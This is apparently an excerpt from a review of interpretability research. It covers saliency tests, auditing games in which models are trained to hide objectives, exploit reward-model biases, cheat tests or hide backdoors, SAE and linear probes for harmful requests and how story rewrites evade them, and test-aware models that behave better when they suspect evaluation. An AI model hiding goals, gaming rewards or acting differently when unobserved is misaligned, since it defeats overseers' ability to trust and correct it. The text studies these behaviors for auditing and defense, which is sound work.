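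Golea's proof was of limited use as a warning, though. He had shown that learning rules directly from data is also NP-hard in many cases, so the proof gave no reason to prefer that to extracting them from a network. Nor did it rule out the approximate methods researchers were already using. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the field may have declined for an unrelated reason, which is that people lost interest in neural networks.

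Bilodeau and colleagues released their proof of the attribution theorem in December 2022, too late to help the researchers who built the program. Integrated gradients and SHAP date from 2017, and control tests had exposed problems with saliency maps by 2018. But the drug example needs no advanced mathematics. With one feature and one reference, a complete attribution is just the difference between two outputs, and two points on a curve can't determine its slope at one of them. Someone could have raised this objection in 2017, before SHAP spread into medicine. It still matters to people who use these methods to decide what to change.

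Méloux and colleagues released their work on circuits in February 2025, a little over two years after the indirect-object circuit but a month before Anthropic's attribution graphs. Earlier tests had shown that published circuits were incomplete, and researchers could hope to fix that by finding the missing parts. But finding more parts doesn't help when several complete explanations all pass the tests. Researchers can instead test each proposed mechanism against explicit rivals, as *Dead Salmons* recommends, rather than checking only whether their own candidate scores well.

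## Tests with known answers and against simpler methods

Researchers usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with, but they can create one by planting a fault or hidden behavior in a model and checking whether people using the method find it. They can also test the method on a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare its performance with that of a simpler method.

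Both kinds of test have a weakness. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally in training. A comparison with a simpler method shows only which is more useful for one task, so a method can do worse even if its explanations are true.

### Planted faults in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of dogs in which each breed always appeared against its own kind of background, so the network could learn to recognize the background instead of the dog. Many saliency methods highlighted the background, but they were little help in finding mislabeled training images. When people had to decide whether a model was defective, they relied mainly on its predictions, not on the saliency maps.

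The researchers knew that the background was the problem, but a real user wouldn't. Adebayo and colleagues tested that situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added signals such as a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to training images, and confirmed that the networks relied on them. Neither saliency maps nor two other kinds of explanation reliably detected the unknown signals. The methods did worst on the blur, which isn't an object that a map can point to. The saliency maps also suggested that networks relied on a signal when they didn't.

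Experts can also supply the correct answer. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Adriel Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven were significantly worse at locating disease than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes.

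A map can miss the radiologists' outline and still be faithful to the network, which may have based its answer on something else in the picture. Saporta and colleagues' test is therefore better evidence of whether a map can guide a doctor to the disease than of whether it is faithful. Planted signals avoid this ambiguity because the researchers know what the network uses.

### A model with a hidden motive

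Researchers can plant a motive in a language model as well as a fault. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores their answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the reward model's errors and to hide that it was doing so.

They first trained it on made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases included harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why.

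*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to discover the model's motive without knowing it beforehand, and three succeeded. The teams' techniques included behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success depended heavily on access to samples of that data, and that the team without it failed. That team also couldn't look inside the model, so its failure doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

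Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, language models that can use tools and investigate on their own. The agents could find the motive with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, but not with one trained on data that left out the fictional paper. The first SAE may therefore have served mostly as an elaborate way to search for documents that revealed the motive.

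### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to this game with a new tool. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector, h, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
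2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces a vector, ĥ, that should match the original.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions leading to a smaller distance become more likely.

The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain most of the information in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the reconstructor's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 4 and the reconstructor's error is 1, the NLA accounts for 1 − 1/4 = 75% of the variation. Their finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80%.

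Descriptions can score well even if they are unreadable or false. The two copies could pass information in a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had another model summarize passages by describing what a language model might be tracking at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This stage alone accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation.

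They then checked for a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But the descriptions contain many false statements, and further training didn't make them rarer. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighboring tokens. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect was too noisy to be a good test of any single claim. Researchers can check statements about the passage by reading it, but they have no such check on statements about the model's reasoning.

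Researchers can, however, test whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the previous line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to the rest of the description. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

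They also used NLAs to estimate how often the model treated a conversation as a test of its behavior without writing that it did. The true rate is unknown, but some changes should raise or lower it. In six evaluations, they pushed the model's activations toward or away from test awareness, and signs of it rose and fell as expected. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. This supports using NLAs to compare situations, but an estimate of 20% doesn't mean that the model treats 20% of conversations as tests.

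### The auditing game with and without training data

For the new round of the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the fictional paper. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. The auditor won if its report established that the audited model knew about the reward model's biases and was exploiting them.

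Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. For example, they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

A success rate of 12% may still be useful because an auditor can run many agents. The chance of at least one success in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, compared with at most 26% at a rate of 3%. But someone would still have to identify the correct report among the wrong ones.

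The conditions favored the NLA in some ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not what they had in common. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had indirectly learned about the fictional paper. It might link a suspicious recipe to the paper even if the activation it was reading contained only the recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbalizer could make such inferences. A correct lead is still useful to an auditor, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence that the model's activations represented the paper when it wrote the recipe.

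Agents with access only to the first stage of the training data, which contained the fictional documents, did well with plain search. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and NLAs gave them no benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misalignment to come from, and NLAs did help them.

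### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Testing a tool on one model with one hidden motive gives only limited evidence of how well it works. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behavior, training two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behavior. In each pair, they trained one version more strictly than the other not to confess.

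An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and most sets added one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

| Extra tool | Works on activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
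| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model must begin its answer with given words | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The figures for text completion, user sampling and prefilling come from versions in which a second language model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than chat. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

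Tools that worked on activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had less strict training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had the same less strict training but had learned from conversations. Where the training against confessing was stricter, they reduced the success rate by about four percentage points. Steering toward honesty was harmful overall because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

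SAEs provided little benefit for any of the four kinds of model, with one exception. This model became skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, where it used features for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. But it succeeded in 15 runs with text completion and in 15 with prefilling. The model was also among the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so it was a favorable case.

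Sometimes the SAE pointed to the answer, but the agent missed it. One hidden behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*. Their results therefore measure the tool and the agent together, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same SAE.

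Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to find. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training of this kind leaves readable traces in a model's activations. An agent that compared activations from before and after the training identified the subject of the training significantly better than agents that only prompted the model. An auditor often won't have a clean earlier version of the model to compare with, and a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave less obvious traces.

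### When researchers already know the concept

In many practical tasks, researchers know what they are looking for and have labeled examples of it. The obvious baseline is then a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few SAE features. Because those features are supposed to be meaningful, one might expect an SAE probe to learn fewer accidental patterns from the training examples and so work better on unfamiliar cases.

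In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE probes with linear probes in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained both to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on new *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE probes did worse. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAE probes may have done worse because the SAEs had no single feature for harmful intent, only narrower ones for weapons, fraud and so on. A probe built on the few features that mattered in training would then miss requests that activate others.

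In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which they expected SAEs to help: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. In each condition, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe. SAE probes did better on some datasets, so the researchers also tried combining them with other methods, but this was not consistently better than combining the other methods alone.

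An accompanying post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly "tricked" the researchers at first, then disappeared once they had worked hard on a baseline. The new results were also substantially more negative than those they had published a few months earlier. The paper notes that previous successes, such as using SAE features to remove bias from a classifier, each came from a single example, with comparisons of varying quality.

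### Changing what a model does

Control is a separate promise from detection, and the usual simple method for it is a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They can calculate one by running the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. If an honest answer gives activations of (2, 1, 0) and a dishonest one gives (1, 1, 2), the vector is (1, 0, −2), and adding it should make the model more honest. Researchers can instead use a feature from an SAE, since each feature already has a direction.

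Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared these methods in *AxBench* (2025), using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The three ratings were combined into one score, which was zero if any rating was zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.24 for steering vectors calculated from differences in average activations and 0.17 for SAE features. The difference vectors were also better than SAE features at detecting concepts, ranking a text that contained the concept above one that didn't about 94% of the time, compared with 70%.

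Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the usual way of choosing features partly explained SAEs' poor steering results. A feature's label normally describes the text that activates it, which may have little to do with how the feature affects the model's output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labeled examples. This removes much of the case against using SAEs for steering, although tripling their AxBench score of 0.17 would still leave them well below prompting.

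Single neurons are another alternative, and they require no second network. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had earlier trained probes limited to a few neurons, or even just one, and found individual neurons highly relevant to particular features, but their search needed labeled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic instead chose neurons by the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and what they contribute to the output.

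These neurons were usually better at spotting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. This makes neurons a sensible first choice when there are no labeled examples. They are also a stronger baseline than keyword search for judging whether an SAE is worth training.

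Simple methods can also fail. A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is in the prompt. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models by steering. A probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to *detect* backdoored behavior worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. So a direction that detects a behavior doesn't necessarily control it.

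Researchers can train an NLA's verbalizer further to answer specific questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from the original model. However, a simpler preparation often worked just as well and took less compute: training a model to reproduce the words that came before an activation.

### Open questions and known concepts

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind did the probing work, described SAEs as "pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses about a system. He said they work less well than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or manipulate.

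The evidence for the second half of this rule is strong for detection. SAE features performed worse than simple methods at detecting harmful intent, in AxBench, and on average across 113 datasets. For steering, Arad and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome of the comparison depends on how researchers choose the features.

The first half has less support, and its best evidence comes from outside safety research. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to look for what distinguishes texts with different outcomes, such as headlines that attract more or fewer clicks. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives and needed far less computing power than recent methods based on language models.

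SAEs rarely helped in the auditing tests, which come closer to the question a safety researcher would ask. They did not reliably raise the win rate in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' game and provided little benefit across the 56 models. However, AI agents did the auditing and overlooked useful evidence, so an experienced researcher with more time might have done better. Kantamneni and colleagues had also hoped that SAEs would help with the open-ended tasks of finding misleading patterns and poor labels in datasets, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple baselines achieved similar results.

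The contrast in Nanda's rule comes partly from which methods can be compared with SAEs. A linear probe needs labeled examples, so researchers can't use one when they don't know what to label. They can still search the training data, have a language model generate hundreds of varied prompts, or read an NLA's descriptions. In the audits so far, each of these methods has beaten SAEs under at least some conditions.

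## What reached practical use

A method may outperform others in a comparison without ever being used outside the research group that built it, while a weaker method may stay in use because it takes few resources to run or because the law requires some kind of explanation. Records of use are therefore separate evidence about whether a research program kept its promises, but they are sparse. Orgad, Barez and colleagues write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that successful applications make up a relatively small fraction of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, reviewers flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as not actionable enough.

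Rule extraction and neuron visualization have few documented uses outside research. Most documented uses involve attribution methods such as SHAP and, since 2025, work inside AI laboratories.

### Engineers, borrowers and fraud analysts

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organizations. Most of the explanations in use were for the organizations' own engineers, who were debugging models, rather than the people affected by the models' decisions.

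One likely reason is that engineers can check explanations. If an attribution suggests that a fraud model relies on account numbers, an engineer can check the data to see whether those numbers reveal the correct label, and remove them if they do. A misleading attribution wastes some of the engineer's time. A borrower who is refused a loan can't check an explanation this way, because they can't look at the data or rerun the model.

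US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, and SHAP is a convenient way to produce a list. Suppose the average approved applicant scores 700 and a refused one scores 640. SHAP might attribute 35 points of the 60-point difference to high card balances, 20 to a short credit history and 5 to recent applications. The lender would then give the first two as reasons in its letter to the applicant.

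The letter shows how this applicant differs from the approved ones, but not what the applicant should change. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that halving the card balances might recover all 35 points or none of them.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their personal data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A company can work this out by rerunning its model with different inputs, without any attribution method. Orgad and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act also requires explanations for high-risk systems. Such laws guarantee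 demand for explanations, whether or not the explanations help borrowers.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Sérgio Jesus, Catarina Belém and colleagues had professional fraud analysts review real transactions. Explanations from SHAP, LIME and a third method made the analysts more accurate than the model's score alone did. But the analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

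### Heat maps in medical products

Several products for reading medical images, such as Lunit INSIGHT CXR for chest X-rays, color or outline the areas they rate as abnormal. Most evidence of benefit comes from tests of whole products. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which covered about 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The system both marked suspicious areas and scored each examination to decide whether one radiologist or two should read it, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the marks. Experiments that separated explanations from predictions, such as Jabbour and colleagues' study of clinicians, found little or no benefit from the explanations.

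Orgad and colleagues argue that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, rather than which pixels mattered. They also say that legal liability and training requirements are barriers to any AI in medicine. One of their examples of success combines GPT-4 with a rule-based system to extract clinical data. Radiologists can check the rules directly, which avoids the problem of explaining a network.

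### Changing a model's sense of being tested

The best-known use of interpretability inside an AI laboratory began with Anthropic's 2025 tests of its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself. But in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its behavior might have been worse in situations that did not look like tests.

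Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report released with the model, describes how researchers suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, partly with steering vectors. They computed one vector by taking the model's activations for the sentence "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and subtracting its activations for a sentence that mentions a conversation but no testing. They then subtracted a multiple of this vector from the model's activations at every token while it worked through a scenario.

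The researchers tried suppressing 14 directions, four from pairs of sentences like these and ten that were features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Suppressing any of them made the model voice suspicion less often. Suppressing some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8% to 9% of the scenarios. Ten random SAE features of the same strength led to no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain them.

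The effect varied between tests. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in a second set of scenarios, about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a third, about financial crimes. The rates stayed below those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and more than 40% of the second. Anthropic concluded that the new model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways. The researchers could not rule out that their vectors mixed test awareness with something else, such as ethical behavior.

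Nanda uses this case to argue against ambitious reverse engineering. He says it contributed nothing, while subtracting one prompt's activations from another's worked. His criticism is fair for circuits, which played no part in the experiment, but it leaves out the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In longer simulated conversations, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behavior, and one of them was an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content.

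The SAE also provided evidence that the subtraction could not. Researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and found that several of the features whose activation on these tests rose most concerned fake or fictional content. This suggested that training had increased the model's test awareness. Anyone who already suspected test awareness could have reached much the same conclusion about behavior without the SAE, by writing the pairs of sentences.

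Test awareness remains a concern. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on behavior.

### Tracing faults before release

Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer example of finding an error. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. For example, one replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned drinking vodka.

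In the model's system card, Anthropic says it examined the activations with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's answers referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and an SAE feature for Russia was active just as early. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same case with natural language autoencoders and found that replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. In five conversations, each with a different language, the model represented that language long before using it.

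This pattern led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The evidence is unusually good because the researchers used the training data to confirm an explanation that came from the activations. A simple search for mismatched languages would also have found these examples, if someone had thought to run it.

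Another case was harder to settle because no record of the model's intentions exists that could confirm an explanation. Researchers asked the model to do some arithmetic with a tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An attribution graph indicated that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that more than on the tool. Descriptions of the activations mentioned deception only once the model was giving its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph, which came from the ambitious program, served as a check on the explanation suggested by the more readable activation descriptions.

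The same researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts for ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations the model never voiced any suspicion. They also found them in two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were about designing evaluations. Anthropic also monitored test-related features during training. These features were active for a genuine reason in about one transcript in 1,000, which helped identify training tasks that seemed artificial to the model.

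Shone and Dunlap looked beyond Anthropic's own models, using single neurons to examine public models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which is a useful warning to anyone relying on those methods.

None of these uses provides assurance that a model is safe. Anthropic uses interpretability to support its argument that a model is safe to use, but doesn't rest the argument on it. One of its risk reports lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven kinds of support for a single claim, that the model could not have undermined its own safety assessment.

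### Probes that monitor users' requests

AI companies also have to detect people who want help with cyberattacks or weapons. A second language model can screen every request, but this might double the cost of running the service. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations the main model has already calculated.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes for detecting cyberattack requests. On the test data, a basic linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The probe gives each token a score and averages the scores, so a large amount of harmless text outweighs a short harmful request. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

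Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over every stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens the probe had learned to treat as important, and took the highest average. In the example, that average is +5. The new probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts.

Overall, the probe was nearly as accurate as the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rate was lower than with either alone when the probe classified the clear cases and the language model classified the 8% on which the probe was uncertain, though the margins of error were wide. The overall score weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks because nearly all users are harmless.

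The probe is still easy to evade. It missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories by another model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs in public versions of Gemini, but the accuracy figures come from test data, not attacks on the live service.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar system at Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language model. The system used less than a fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's baseline classifier and an eighth of the compute of a two-stage version without probes. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of conversations.

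These are the best-measured benefits in the record. They come from linear probes, a simple technique that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2016, four years before *Zoom In*.

### Investigating incidents

In 2026, interpretability researchers also began to investigate misbehavior outside planned tests. Anthropic disclosed cybersecurity incidents involving its models in July and September. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

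Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into such investigations, including the September assessment and another of an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Nanda had earlier proposed this kind of work, using a hypothetical case in which a model puts a serious security flaw into the code that monitors it. Developers would need to know whether the model was confused or attempting sabotage, and they would need evidence strong enough to justify a response.

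Investigators usually lack evidence like the faulty training examples that settled the language-switching case. The tools that turn activations into text also produce false statements, so a plausible account of a model's motives needs a further test, such as checking whether removing the suspected cause changes the behavior. Lindsey also thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because some newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

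### What the ambitious programs contributed

| Use | Tool | Relation to circuits and SAEs | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Differences in activations, and SAE features | Simple method was enough for steering | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9% in one test |
| Explaining Claude Opus 4.6's language switching | Activation oracle | SAE feature agreed | Researchers found the faulty training data |
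| Detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini | Probe | None needed | Accuracy close to a language model's at under 1/10,000 of the cost |
| Detecting weapons requests to Claude | Linear probes with a language model | None needed | Eight times cheaper than without probes |

The ambitious programs contributed people and working habits even where their tools went unused. Nanda and Joshua Engels, who had both worked on the comparisons in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, co-wrote the Gemini paper. Its new probe builds on *attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues credit that design to Kantamneni and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025. Researchers who had spent years working with activations were well placed to notice why a probe failed and to fix it.

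According to Orgad and colleagues, the discovery of induction heads also directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, by identifying a mechanism for using earlier text that previous models of Mamba's type had lacked. This was a practical benefit, although the founders of the circuits program had presented their work mainly as a route to understanding and safety.

### Discoveries from scientific models

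Researchers have also looked for new knowledge in networks trained on scientific data. The best-confirmed case in medicine predates the current wave of SAE research. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (*Nature*, December 2023), Felix Wong and colleagues trained networks to predict which compounds kill the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. For promising compounds, they searched for a small part of the molecule that was enough to keep the predicted activity high. They grouped the compounds into classes by these parts, then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. One class worked against drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice.

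The experiments confirm that the compounds work, but they are weaker evidence that the explanations were essential, because the networks' predictions alone could also have led to active compounds. The explanations added a shared structure that chemists could recognize and build on. The method is closer to attribution than to circuit analysis, since it identifies which part of an input is enough to produce the output.

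SAEs have produced a smaller confirmed result. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on a protein model and found features that matched known parts of proteins. Some of these features were also active on proteins whose database entries didn't mention the matching part. In one case, other evidence confirmed that the label was missing from the database. Such corrections are useful to biologists, but this one involved a kind of part that was already known.

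Companies make larger claims in their announcements. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* reports that the company's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Biologists already know much of that tree, so the result is a good check that the model has learned real biology, but it is not a discovery. Goodfire says only that it can "imagine" recovering new biological principles.

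In January 2026 the company reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Working with the biotechnology company Prima Mente, it concluded that the model relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. Other laboratories can test this claim directly by measuring fragment lengths in new groups of patients.

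## Program reviews and dated forecasts

Leaders of three of the largest interpretability programs have published assessments of their own programs. A few forecasters also recorded predictions before the results came in, so readers can check how predictable those results were.

### DARPA's user studies

DARPA's explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that explained their own decisions, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The teams' user studies involved more than 10,000 people, most of them online. In 2021 David Gunning, who had started the program, and Matt Turek, who was running it when it ended, reviewed the results with two colleagues in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective*.

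Gunning, Turek and their colleagues reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. They also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

Hase and Bansal's experiment with students showed that preferences are weak evidence of a benefit. More surprisingly, the retrospective found that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. This fits poorly with Jabbour and colleagues' study of clinicians and the first apartment-price experiments. The retrospective pools many teams' studies of different tasks, so it can't settle the disagreement. DARPA kept its promise to measure results, but it found only that explanations help under some conditions, which is less than the "appropriate trust"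 it had hoped for.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 1, 2025), Neel Nanda, Joshua Engels and six colleagues announced that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They were "disappointed by the amount of progress" from such work, including their own.

The team gave several reasons for thinking the goal was still far off. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and it isn't just noise, because larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left over. When researchers disable part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Models have also become harder to study. A current model may write pages of reasoning, choosing each word partly at random, then use a tool and react to the result, so there is no longer a single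 calculation to trace. Some researchers build networks that are readable by design, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

The team was most critical of its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what an SAE with a given error could be trusted to do. Nanda and colleagues wrote that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

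They learned much more once they tried SAEs on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but their comparison with linear probes mostly contradicted this. They also say that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract idea such as "this is a test", but the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not support this. In one result they mention, SAEs did make better classifiers for personal information, though the SAE did worse on English-only data.

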